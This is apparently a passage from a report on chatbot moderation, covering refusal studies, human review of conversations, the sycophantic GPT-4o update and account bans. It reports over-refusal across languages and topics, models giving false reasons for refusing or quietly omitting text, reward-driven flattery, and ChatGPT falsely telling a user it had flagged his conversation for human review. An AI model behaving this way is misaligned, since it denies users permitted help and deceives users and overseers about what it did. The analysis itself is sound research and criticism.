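Some separate evidence suggests that training data matters. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, describes a study that American university researchers published in *Nature* in May 2026. They asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy, and its answer in English was that China is not generally considered one, while its answer in Chinese was that it depends on how you define democracy. The researchers attribute such differences to state influence over the text available in each language,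 and found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to sway the chatbots. Tang, reporting for the Associated Press, also asked several AI companies about the Board's findings and got no immediate reply.

The models' responses may also reflect caution about the user's safety. The flyer request began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned, and nothing in its wording showed that the Board had sent it from Australia. It could reasonably be read as coming from someone in Bangkok, where handing out the flyer could lead to prison. The opinion results fit this explanation. When models advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. None of the Board's prompts described a protest in Brisbane, although the Board worries about a demonstrator there who wants to speak out against Saudi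 Arabia.

Even if the refusals were meant to protect users, refusing was a poor way to do it. A dissident in Bangkok is probably a better judge of the risk than the model, and writing the flyer and adding a warning would have left the decision to her.

The study has other limits. The Board used only English, reached the models through developer interfaces and switched off the cloud companies' extra filters, so its figures don't show what people see on a chatbot's own site. It also counted a neutral flyer as a refusal. Models change quickly, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

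### Languages and locations

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tested the effects of both the user's language and location. They presented the work, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, in February 2026 at NDSS, a network security conference. They collected 1,118 sensitive questions and statements about politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and general dangers, translated them into 13 languages, and put samples to 15 models. They reached eight of the models online, using connections that made their requests appear to come from 12 countries. They collected more than 700,000 replies in all.

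Hard moderation here means an outright refusal. Soft moderation means a reply that dodges the question, buries the answer in disclaimers, leaves out details or gives false information. Hard and soft moderation together affected 33.8% of replies to Zulu prompts, 27.6% to German and 22.4% to Portuguese. German prompts drew the most outright refusals, and Zulu prompts drew the most soft moderation.

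Lipphardt and colleagues suspect that models are overly cautious in Zulu because they have seen little of it, or that their software splits harmless Zulu words into fragments that resemble forbidden ones. But the models may simply be worse at Zulu. Irrelevant answers and factual errors count as soft moderation, so a model that misunderstood a question would seem to be censoring it. Zulu speakers get worse answers either way, but loosening the rules won't help if the problem is poor Zulu.

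Soft moderation also includes some replies that most people would want. For example, in response to the statement that gay people are a burden on society, Gemini disagreed and said that everyone deserves respect. The researchers counted this as moderation because Gemini didn't go along with the user. Their overall rate of 52.8% for hate speech is therefore little help in estimating how common wrongful refusals are.

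Requests from Russia had the highest moderation rate of any location, at 33.0% against an average of 29.8%, but this may just reflect which models were available there. Only three of the eight online models accepted requests from Russia, and one of them was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest rate in the whole study. A comparison within one model is more convincing. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50% of replies about German politics when the requests came from India, about 35% when they came from Germany and about 29% when they came from Brazil. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat each query several times, which would have reduced chance variation.

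The choice of model made a much bigger difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 54.4% of its replies to the statements about sexuality chosen for Germany, while GPT-4.1 moderated 6.9%. The online version of DeepSeek moderated 41.4% of its replies to those about religion in China, while GPT-4o-mini moderated 1.7%. A user who can switch between companies can avoid much of this moderation. But of the eight online models, only DeepSeek's answered requests from Cuba and Iran.

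### Changes that nobody announces

A provider can also change what its model refuses without telling anyone. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman to detect such changes. They gathered 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics, and every two weeks asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page. Wikipedia's tone is neutral, so any refusal is probably due to the subject. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that developers can use to check text.

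Refusals were rare overall. In September 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages, DeepSeek about 2.6% and GPT-4.1 3.9%. DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages on topics sensitive in China. The moderation endpoint flagged 2.4% of the pages, mostly for violence. One flagged page, about Joe Biden's family, described the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter.

The researchers take GPT-5's lower refusal rate as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that it refuses less than GPT-4.1. But 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the page, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, both models would have refusal rates of roughly 1.1% or 1.2%. GPT-5 may refuse to repeat long pages much less often than GPT-4.1 does, but refuse to discuss sensitive ones about as often.

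Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image jumped from 20% to 60%, during heavy news coverage of the war in Gaza. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion jumped from zero to 20%, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication. OpenAI had announced no change on abortion. Each topic has at most ten pages, so a few refusals can change the percentage a lot. The rise on abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

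Dai and colleagues checked whether the abortion refusals were random by repeating some requests 100 times with GPT-4.1, whose refusals on the subject had also risen. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular monitoring, so the result of a single request can easily be misleading. The repeated tests show that GPT-4.1 consistently refused some pages on abortion, but there are no such tests from before the rise, so they are weaker evidence of a change. The researchers acknowledge that the link to Texas is speculation. Few people ask a chatbot to repeat encyclopedia pages, so the refusal rates may not apply to ordinary questions.

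### How people take a refusal

Dai and colleagues summarise earlier user studies, which found that people generally prefer refusals that include an explanation and alternatives over bare denials. This is what one would expect from research on procedural justice.

A model's explanation for refusing may be false. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the Wikipedia page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, citing its "extraordinary length", although it had repeated more than 380 longer ones. Both GPT models sometimes cited copyright, even though Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to reproduce its text with attribution. The Oversight Board warns that models present such reasons confidently, as if they were factual accounts of their behaviour.

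A provider that trained its model to give the refusals users rated highest could therefore teach it to give pleasant, plausible but untrue explanations. Users would be more satisfied, because they can't check the reasons they get. They might also trust the model more, until someone noticed that it had written the same flyer about a different president. A brief "I can't help with that" is annoying, but it doesn't mislead users about the reason for the refusal.

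Newer models also refuse less openly. Dai and colleagues found that they sometimes replace or remove parts of a text while seeming to comply, and call this deceptive. A partial answer can be useful, and GPT-5 openly declined to repeat a page on ethnic stereotypes and offered a neutral summary instead. But a student who isn't told about an omission may hand in an essay without knowing that something is missing, whereas an open refusal would have prompted her to look elsewhere.

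### What adults may ask for

Sometimes the model applies a rule correctly, but people disagree with the rule itself. Suppose the novelist's next book is an erotic romance, and she wants help with a scene that would be legal to publish in her country. ChatGPT restricts such requests, and OpenAI has spent more than a year deciding whether to relax the restrictions for adults.

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" from December. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*, Altman admitted that restrictions meant to protect mental health had made the chatbot less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. The company's principle was to treat adult users like adults. In *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, Nolan (2025) asked whether OpenAI could keep ChatGPT safe after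 the change. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* that the announcement drew heavy criticism and that Altman defended it within days.

OpenAI then postponed the launch twice. The second time, it said that it still believed in the principle but that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on *Financial Times* reporting, gives several reasons. When engineers trained models on data that included sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy emotional attachments, and one warned of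 a "sexy suicide coach". Some investors thought the small commercial gain did not justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

Determining users' ages was another obstacle, because OpenAI's age prediction was wrong for about 10% of users in internal tests. That figure includes both children mistaken for adults, who could see explicit material, and adults mistaken for children, who would only lose access to it. Checking identity documents would probably reduce both errors, but a novelist who wanted to write a love scene with the model would then have to show a company her passport.

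OpenAI says it wants to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to offer an adult-content option in ChatGPT. In September 2026 the option still had no launch date and the restrictions still applied, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article from the Brazilian news outlet Crítica.

The safety objections seem strong enough to justify a delay, especially the failure to keep illegal scenarios out. They are a weaker case for a permanent ban, since better filters and age checks could meet some of them. The way OpenAI made the decision also weakens the decision's legitimacy. Staff, advisers and investors all influenced it, but the reporting describes no formal role for the adults whose requests the company would keep refusing. A user might accept restrictions that protect children but object to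 letting investors' worries about OpenAI's image determine what she can write.

### Free expression and safety

Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, assesses such restrictions under international human rights law, starting from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to seek, receive and share information. A state may limit that right only through a clear law, for a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights or public order, and no more than is necessary and proportionate. The covenant binds states, but under United Nations principles, companies should also respect human rights. Wisniak accepts that a platform may set stricter rules than human rights law would, if they are necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory.

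Most of the report concerns social media companies that use language models as moderators, but the test also works for chatbots. Claude's refusals to criticise certain leaders fail at the first step because the rule Claude cited didn't match what it did. OpenAI's limits on erotica do better because protecting children is a legitimate aim, so the argument is mainly about whether keeping the material from every adult is proportionate.

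Wisniak also worries that many products depend on a few models. A bias in one model spreads to every product built on it, and the businesses that built those products may not notice. For example, a charity that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to draft campaign material might conclude that flyers about Saudi Arabia were too sensitive for any software to write. The US Federal Trade Commission is concerned that AI companies secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. Calvert, who writes from a free-speech perspective, thinks the Board's findings deserve more attention than this concern because nearly all the Commission's examples are hypothetical.

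The case for caution is that people can get around a wrongful refusal by rephrasing the request, asking another chatbot or doing the task themselves, but nobody can undo an attack or a suicide that a chatbot helped with. A provider also can't see who is asking, so it has to choose one response for everyone who might plausibly send the same words. This argument is decisive for requests for help with a nerve agent, because the potential harm is enormous and few people have a good reason to ask.

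The argument for refusing is much weaker when the request is for a satirical limerick about a king, because the likely harm is small and most people who ask have good reasons. The claim that users can go elsewhere also fails when several models refuse the same request, or when only one is available in their country. But failing to block harmful content can also restrict speech. As Wisniak points out, people who face abuse and threats online often stop taking part, so a service that blocked nothing wouldn't be the freest for everybody.

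### One rule or many

A provider with users worldwide also has to decide whose limits to apply. If it has one rule for everyone and makes it strict enough for Thailand, an Australian can't get help mocking the Thai king, though no Australian law forbids it. If the rule is as permissive as American law, the provider disregards limits that other democracies have chosen, such as Germany's ban on Holocaust denial. Either way, many users will live under a rule that neither they nor their representatives helped make, and they may reasonably question a California company's right to impose it.

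Local rules would avoid some of this. Social media companies sometimes block a post only in the country whose law forbids it, which the Oversight Board considers less restrictive than removing it everywhere. A chatbot provider could do the same, refusing only users in Thailand and giving the Australian her limerick. But the provider would then be enforcing Thai law against the people who most need to criticise the king. It could argue that it must obey the law where it operates, but Thais who think the law unjust are unlikely to see the company as neutral. Users in different countries would also get different answers to the same question, perhaps without knowing it.

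The Board wants companies to publish the government requests that affect their models and their policies for handling such requests. It also wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction or government pressure has influenced a reply, and to name the country. This would make local rules easier to accept, because a provider that deliberately blocks something in Thailand can say why. It would help less with refusals like Claude's. If those came from patterns in the training data, there may be no government request or rule to disclose, and Anthropic would have to find the pattern by testing before it could tell anyone.

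## Human review of conversations and model updates

Some human reviewers read users' conversations with a chatbot, and others test new versions of the model before release. Both groups are supposed to catch what automatic checks get wrong. Whether they can depends on how many reviewers there are, what they see, and whether anyone has to act on what they find.

### Who reads the conversations

A small team at OpenAI reviews conversations flagged for planned violence, according to the company's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). As of August 2025, OpenAI did not refer users to the police if they were a danger only to themselves, out of respect for their privacy. Since May 2026, adults have been able to nominate a friend or relative in advance for such cases. OpenAI may alert this person if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious concern, according to *Introducing Trusted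 Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

A user can remain dangerous even after a reviewer has properly read their conversations. Before the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, for example, OpenAI staff had reviewed the attacker's account and closed it without telling the police.

Investigators, by contrast, follow a lead across many accounts, and often beyond ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that started with AI-generated social media posts. The inquiry led to a supposed think tank in Israel, whose website carried copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts and published its findings.

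The largest known group of people reading user conversations does so to improve the model's replies, not to find dangerous users. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and to rate and criticise the replies. Internal documents show the contractors training ChatGPT to flatter less and to stop presenting itself as human. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it admits that sensitive details can get through.

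Other providers also use human readers. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review to improve its models. Google's privacy notice for Gemini has warned people for years not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Much less is known about how either company's safety reviewers work, or whether xAI has many.

### How many readers it would take

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the safety reviewers as a "tiny group" who have to search through millions of messages and can't keep up. One former reader, Sarah, felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living.

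A tiny group of readers probably could not keep up with the flags. In the hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day, the original classifier produced about 101,000 flags a day. If a reader spends five minutes on each and works eight hours a day, the service needs about 1,050 readers. The table also shows the better classifier and the two-stage system from the same example.

| Screening system | Flags a day | Hours of reading | Full-time readers |
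|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 101,000 | 8,400 | 1,050 |
| Better classifier | 11,000 | 910 | 114 |
| Two stages | 1,900 | 160 | 20 |

A company would need 1,050 readers on duty every day, because conversations also arrive at weekends. If its staff work five days a week, it would have to employ about 1,470 people, plus more to cover holidays and breaks.

Five minutes is also rather short. In that time a reviewer can read the last few exchanges and glance at the account's history, but can't read the novelist's manuscript.

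The numbers are invented, but a real estimate gives a similar result. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. To spend five minutes a week on each of them, OpenAI would need nearly 1,170 full-time readers for this one kind of problem.

A provider with too few readers must choose which flags to read, which is called triage. Suppose the invented service uses the original classifier and has 20 readers, who can read about 1,900 of the 101,000 flagged conversations, or 2%. If they choose at random, they will find about 18 of the 950 real threats that were flagged. If they read every flagged conversation, they would have less than six seconds for each.

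Most providers would presumably read the highest-scoring conversations first, which should find far more than 18. But this is more likely to catch people who threaten openly. The man who has spent a month telling a chatbot about a former colleague never writes anything that scores very high, so his conversations stay near the bottom of the ranking, and 20 readers never get that far.

A slight shortage of staff causes delays instead. With the better classifier, 100 readers would review 9,600 of the 10,950 flags each day, leaving 1,350 unread. After a month, the backlog would be about 40,000 conversations. If the readers took them in order of arrival, each new flag would wait more than four days, and a user who planned to act within a few days might do so before anyone read the conversation.

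### Reading threats for a living

With better screening, the service needs far fewer readers, but their work is grimmer. A reader who spends five minutes on each conversation reads 96 a day. With the original classifier, about one of those would contain a real threat, and the rest would be false alarms such as fiction, talk about tennis, or complaints about a brother. With the two-stage system, about 45 would contain real threats, from people who may intend to hurt someone.

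The effects of similar work on staff are well documented. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic* (2023), by Billy Perrigo in *Time*, describes workers at Sama, an outsourcing company, who labelled passages about child abuse, murder, torture and suicide so that OpenAI could train a classifier to recognise such text. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. They said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, though Sama put the number at 70. Sama offered counselling, but the workers said it was unhelpful and that pressure to be productive made it hard to attend.

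Those workers were labelling examples and could do nothing for the people in them. A safety reviewer has some power to act, which may make the job more bearable. That power may also make the job worse, because a reviewer who dismisses a flag can later learn from the news that it was a mistake. Exhaustion is also a problem for users, since a reviewer is unlikely to read the ninetieth conversation of the day as carefully as the first.

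### When nobody was reading

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so having more people read conversations would not have helped with the first wave of users who lost touch with reality.

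OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on how to answer suicidal users. But a safeguard that works on one reply at a time doesn't show staff that thousands of people are spending whole nights talking to the chatbot about cosmic secrets. The company's leaders noticed in March 2025 because some of these users sent them puzzling emails about it. The newspaper eventually found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died.

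Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, tried to get a person to review his conversation with ChatGPT. Over about three weeks and 300 hours, ChatGPT had convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical formula of limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. Brooks had no history of mental illness. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the whole conversation, and Nolan (2025) reported the results in the *Fortune* article *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

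When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been feeding his delusions, it told him that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It added that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident. None of this was true, because ChatGPT had no means of reporting a conversation to staff. But it was so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked whether the company had added one.

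The false promise did harm of its own. Someone who believes that experts are already looking at his case has less reason to ask anybody else for help. Brooks nevertheless wrote to OpenAI's support staff several times, describing the psychological harm and including extracts from the conversation. According to Adler, the replies were mostly generic, and some explained how to change ChatGPT's personalisation settings. Nobody passed the case to the safety team. (Brooks broke free with the help of a different company's chatbot, Gemini.)

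Adler also found that OpenAI had classifiers that could have detected how heavily ChatGPT was validating Brooks, but that nobody had connected their results to any action. Brooks reported the problem himself, and it still didn't reach anyone with the authority to act. OpenAI responded that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the model's replies to people in distress, which doesn't address what happened to Brooks's emails.

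Even if a support worker had passed the case on, reviewing it well would have been hard. The conversation ran to more than a million words, which would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A reviewer would have had to rely on extracts or a software-written summary. For Brooks this would probably have been enough, since almost any extract from the later weeks would have looked alarming.

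### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT agreed with Brooks so readily partly because of how OpenAI trained and tested its models. The company has described one failure of that process in unusual detail. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within two days, it was clear that the new version was highly sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of honesty.

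During this kind of training, the model writes replies, a system rates them, and highly rated replies become more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether the reply is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them. Together with other changes, the new signal weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

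OpenAI tested the update in four main ways before release. Automated tests measured general behaviour and skills such as mathematics and coding, and the results looked good. Safety tests focused mostly on malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health. In an A/B test, which compares how different groups of users respond to different versions, people liked the new version and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back to it daily. Finally, experienced staff talked to the model at length, which the company calls a "vibe check", and some of them thought something was off.

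Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The newspaper's sources say that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate the user and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never made it into a formal test report. But if the newspaper's sources are right, managers overrode a warning that described the later problem fairly precisely.

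OpenAI admits that it had to choose between the good test results and the testers' misgivings, and that releasing the update was "the wrong call". Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem, because flattery tends to make people like a product and return to it. The test was also not sensitive enough to detect harm to a small group. Suppose OpenAI had tested the update on 100,000 people and 0.07% of them, or 70 people, had shown possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if all 70 had stopped using ChatGPT, the share of users who returned would have fallen by only 0.07 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. People with delusions may well return more often, in which case they would have made the update look slightly better.

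Users found the problem almost at once. One jokingly asked whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Others got worse replies. When one user said they had stopped taking their medication and left their family, ChatGPT praised them for taking control of their life, according to the Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by *The Observer*.

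Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The correction was fast, but it depended on a fault so comical that people posted examples on social media. They would not have joked about a change that made ChatGPT slightly more willing to agree with lonely people.

The rollback also didn't end the problem, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was itself too flattering. Altman acknowledged this when he described "the last couple of" updates as sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept that version to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

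OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception and flattery as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is its testers' judgement and the A/B test results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain the known limitations of every update, even a small one.

Some evidence suggests that later models improved. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced inadequate replies by 65–80%. The Pulitzer Center reports that Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, tested five models on a simulated user who became steadily more delusional. GPT-4o validated the delusions, while the newer GPT-5.2 was consistently safe. These results suggest that better training works, but they don't show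 that testers can now stop a release.

The commercial pressure hasn't gone away. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that aimed for a 5% rise in daily users by the end of the year. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also points to cuts in OpenAI's safety staff in the year before the update, including the closure of its superalignment team in May 2024. That team worked on controlling future AI systems far more capable than people, so it might not have caught a flattering chatbot. The testers OpenAI still had noticed a problem, but the company released the update anyway.

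### Is a human in the loop enough?

Companies and governments often answer worries about automated decisions by promising a "human in the loop", someone who checks what the software does. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government software. Green argued that people mostly can't do the checking these policies require. Green also argued that, by relying on this checking anyway, the policies make faulty software seem acceptable and shift the blame for its errors onto the person checking it.

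Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, support the claim that checking is hard. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

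A content reviewer probably has an even harder task than a radiologist, who can refer to agreed standards and may later learn from a biopsy whether a reading was correct. If the software also explains in writing why it flagged a conversation, the reviewer may find the explanation persuasive even when it contains invented material. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of its gpt-oss-safeguard models can contain such material.

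Reviewers can also trust flags too little. If 99 flags in 100 are false, they get used to dismissing them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading conversations isn't the same as searching images, but a threat that turns up about once a day among 96 conversations is roughly as rare. Reviewers may therefore learn to ignore a classifier that raises many false flags, and may rely too much on an accurate one.

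Human review can still be useful. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But where people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination tended to do better still. In moderation, this supports giving reviewers information the classifier lacked, such as the novelist's manuscript or the account's earlier conversations.

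Providers could also test their reviewers. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage to see whether staff notice them, and a provider could mix invented threats into the review queue in the same way. It could also ask some reviewers to decide before they see the classifier's score, and measure how much the score changes reviewers' decisions.

Green would put the burden of proof on organisations, which would have to justify using the software at all and show that human oversight works before relying on it. Requiring them to justify the software makes little sense for chatbots, because no provider could read 100 million conversations a day without it. But the demand for evidence suits chatbots well. Before OpenAI or any other provider cites its reviewers as a safeguard, it should be able to say how many flags they read, how long they take and how often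 they catch the planted mistakes.

The experiments on automation bias leave out whether reviewers have the authority to act on what they find, which mattered in the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's testers did not overtrust the model, and they had enough time with it and enough experience to notice the problem. But they could not stop the release, and the people who could gave more weight to the A/B test.

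The same thing happened on a smaller scale with reminders to take a break. According to the MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which carries a version of the newspaper's article, OpenAI safety researchers had the idea after a study with the lab found that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes. They weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small. OpenAI didn't act on the idea until reports of serious harm came in months later. The study may have been too small, but a break reminder takes little work to add and is fairly harmless, so weak evidence should have been enough.

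OpenAI's outside advisers also seem to have limited information about the company. A member of its eight-person council on wellbeing told *The Observer* that the council talks to employees who already take these issues seriously, and doesn't know how seriously the rest of the company takes them. Council members also don't know how OpenAI calculated its figure for users with signs of psychosis or mania.

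### What review costs in privacy

More thorough review means strangers read more private conversations. In the invented example, reviewers who read every conversation flagged by the original classifier would see about 105 harmless ones for each real threat. They would see about ten with the better classifier and about one with two stages. A more accurate classifier therefore protects privacy as well as saving money, at least if the provider doesn't use the time saved to search for more kinds of misconduct.

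People may accept this to prevent a murder. Reading chats to improve the product is harder to justify, particularly when users don't expect it. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that they didn't think users would imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Removing usernames helps, but a neighbour could easily recognise a woman who describes her divorce, her employer and her small town. Removing them also makes it harder to help users in danger, because a contractor who comes across a suicidal user presumably can't tell who it is.

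In Europe, providers have a legal duty to tell people how they use personal data. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that the European Union's top court ruled in 2025 that this duty falls on the company that collects the data. OpenAI therefore couldn't leave disclosure to the firms that supply its contractors. A sentence deep in a privacy policy might be legally sufficient, but it would do little for the trust of users who learn about the review from a news story.

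Conversations may also have to be disclosed in a lawsuit, even if staff don't read them. In July 2025 Altman said on a podcast that if someone discusses their most sensitive problems with ChatGPT and there is then a lawsuit, "we could be required to produce that", as Smith (2025) reported for *Dazed*. Altman thought that such conversations should have the same protection as those with a therapist. But a therapist who reads a client's file has professional duties to that client, unlike a contractor paid to rate replies.

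Providers can learn a lot from conversations without anyone reading them individually. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this. Claude summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a description of each group that leaves out private details. The system discards groups so small that someone could be identified from them. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, the system recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

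Clio has been useful for moderation. It exposed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, and showed that Anthropic's classifiers were wrongly flagging people who asked about combat in Dungeons & Dragons. If OpenAI had run a similar tool in early 2025, it might have noticed a growing group of conversations about secret formulas and conscious machines well before the emails reached Altman.

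The same design makes Clio poor at finding one dangerous person. A man planning to attack a former colleague doesn't belong to a large group, so the rule that protects everyone else's privacy also hides him. To stop him, someone would still have to read his conversation and connect it to an account.

OpenAI plans to minimize how often people read users' chats. While resisting a demand from *The New York Times* for users' chats in a lawsuit, OpenAI said it was working towards encrypting messages on the user's device to make them unreadable to anyone else, "even OpenAI". Fully automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious ones, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small, highly vetted team.

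This is harder for a chatbot than for a messaging app because the chatbot's model has to process the text to answer it, while a messaging app only has to deliver it. OpenAI would need a way for the model and the safety software to work on conversations that its staff can't open. It would also need an exception for serious cases, with software deciding when to use it. Each false positive would open a private conversation to a stranger, and if the software missed a case like Brooks's, no employee could find it by chance.

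## Account bans, explanations and appeals

When a classifier or reviewer finds a breach, the provider has to decide what to do about the account. It has several options that are more severe than refusing a request but less severe than calling the police.

### Warnings, ended chats and pauses

According to Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a block by the company's real-time filters doesn't by itself mean that the user broke a rule. A novelist could have a dozen questions about rifles blocked and remain in good standing. If Anthropic suspects a breach, it can warn her, slow down her use, or ban her.

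OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as a chance to change and says further violations may lead to restrictions or permanent deactivation. For businesses that use its developer interface, Anthropic bases warnings on the amount of rule-breaking across the whole account. The developer of a homework app with a million pupils could therefore get a warning because of a few hundred of them, and may struggle to work out which ones if it never assigned them identifiers.

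Ending a chat is a mild penalty if the user can open another. This is presumably why OpenAI plans to pause accounts after several chats that fixate on violence (Reuters, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026). Claude can end chats in extreme cases, but Anthropic has told it not to when users show signs that they might hurt themselves or cause imminent harm to others, according to the news story *Anthropic claude ai chatbot end harmful conversations*.

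Under these two policies, if a man keeps describing how he would hurt a former colleague, ChatGPT may end the chat, while Claude is supposed to keep talking if the danger seems imminent. Continuing the chat might calm him down, and his next messages might show a reviewer how serious he is. But a model can become less safe in long conversations, so it might end up encouraging him. The better policy depends on what such users do after a chat ends, which a provider could study by comparing their later conversations.

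Anthropic also penalises conduct that has no human victim. Its usage policy forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", a rule Kimmins (2026) reported in the Daily Beast article *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*. The word "needless" presumably exempts a novelist writing a villain who torments a robot. Still, people who are sure that a chatbot can't suffer may not accept that a company has the right to punish them for insulting one.

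Some users lose access to their accounts for reasons other than misconduct. OpenAI may suspend an account it thinks has been hacked, and may deactivate one whose owner doesn't complete an identity check. In Italy, users have 60 days to verify their age before OpenAI disables their account.

### Keeping banned people out

A ban achieves little if the person can simply open another account. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI closed the first. Providers tend to keep their detection methods secret, but the obvious signs are a phone number, payment card, device or internet address that a new account shares with a banned one. Any of these can lead a provider to suspect the wrong person, such as the banned user's flatmate or someone who bought their old phone.

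Anthropic forbids banned users from opening a new account or using an existing one, and forbids anyone else from giving them access. If the company bans the novelist by mistake and her husband lets her use his account, both of them have broken the rules. Opening a second account would also give Anthropic a valid reason to ban her. An appeal is the only permitted way for her to regain access.

Bans also hurt legitimate users more than spammers. A spammer with thousands of accounts loses almost nothing when one is closed, but a paying customer may lose years of conversations and the tools she works with.

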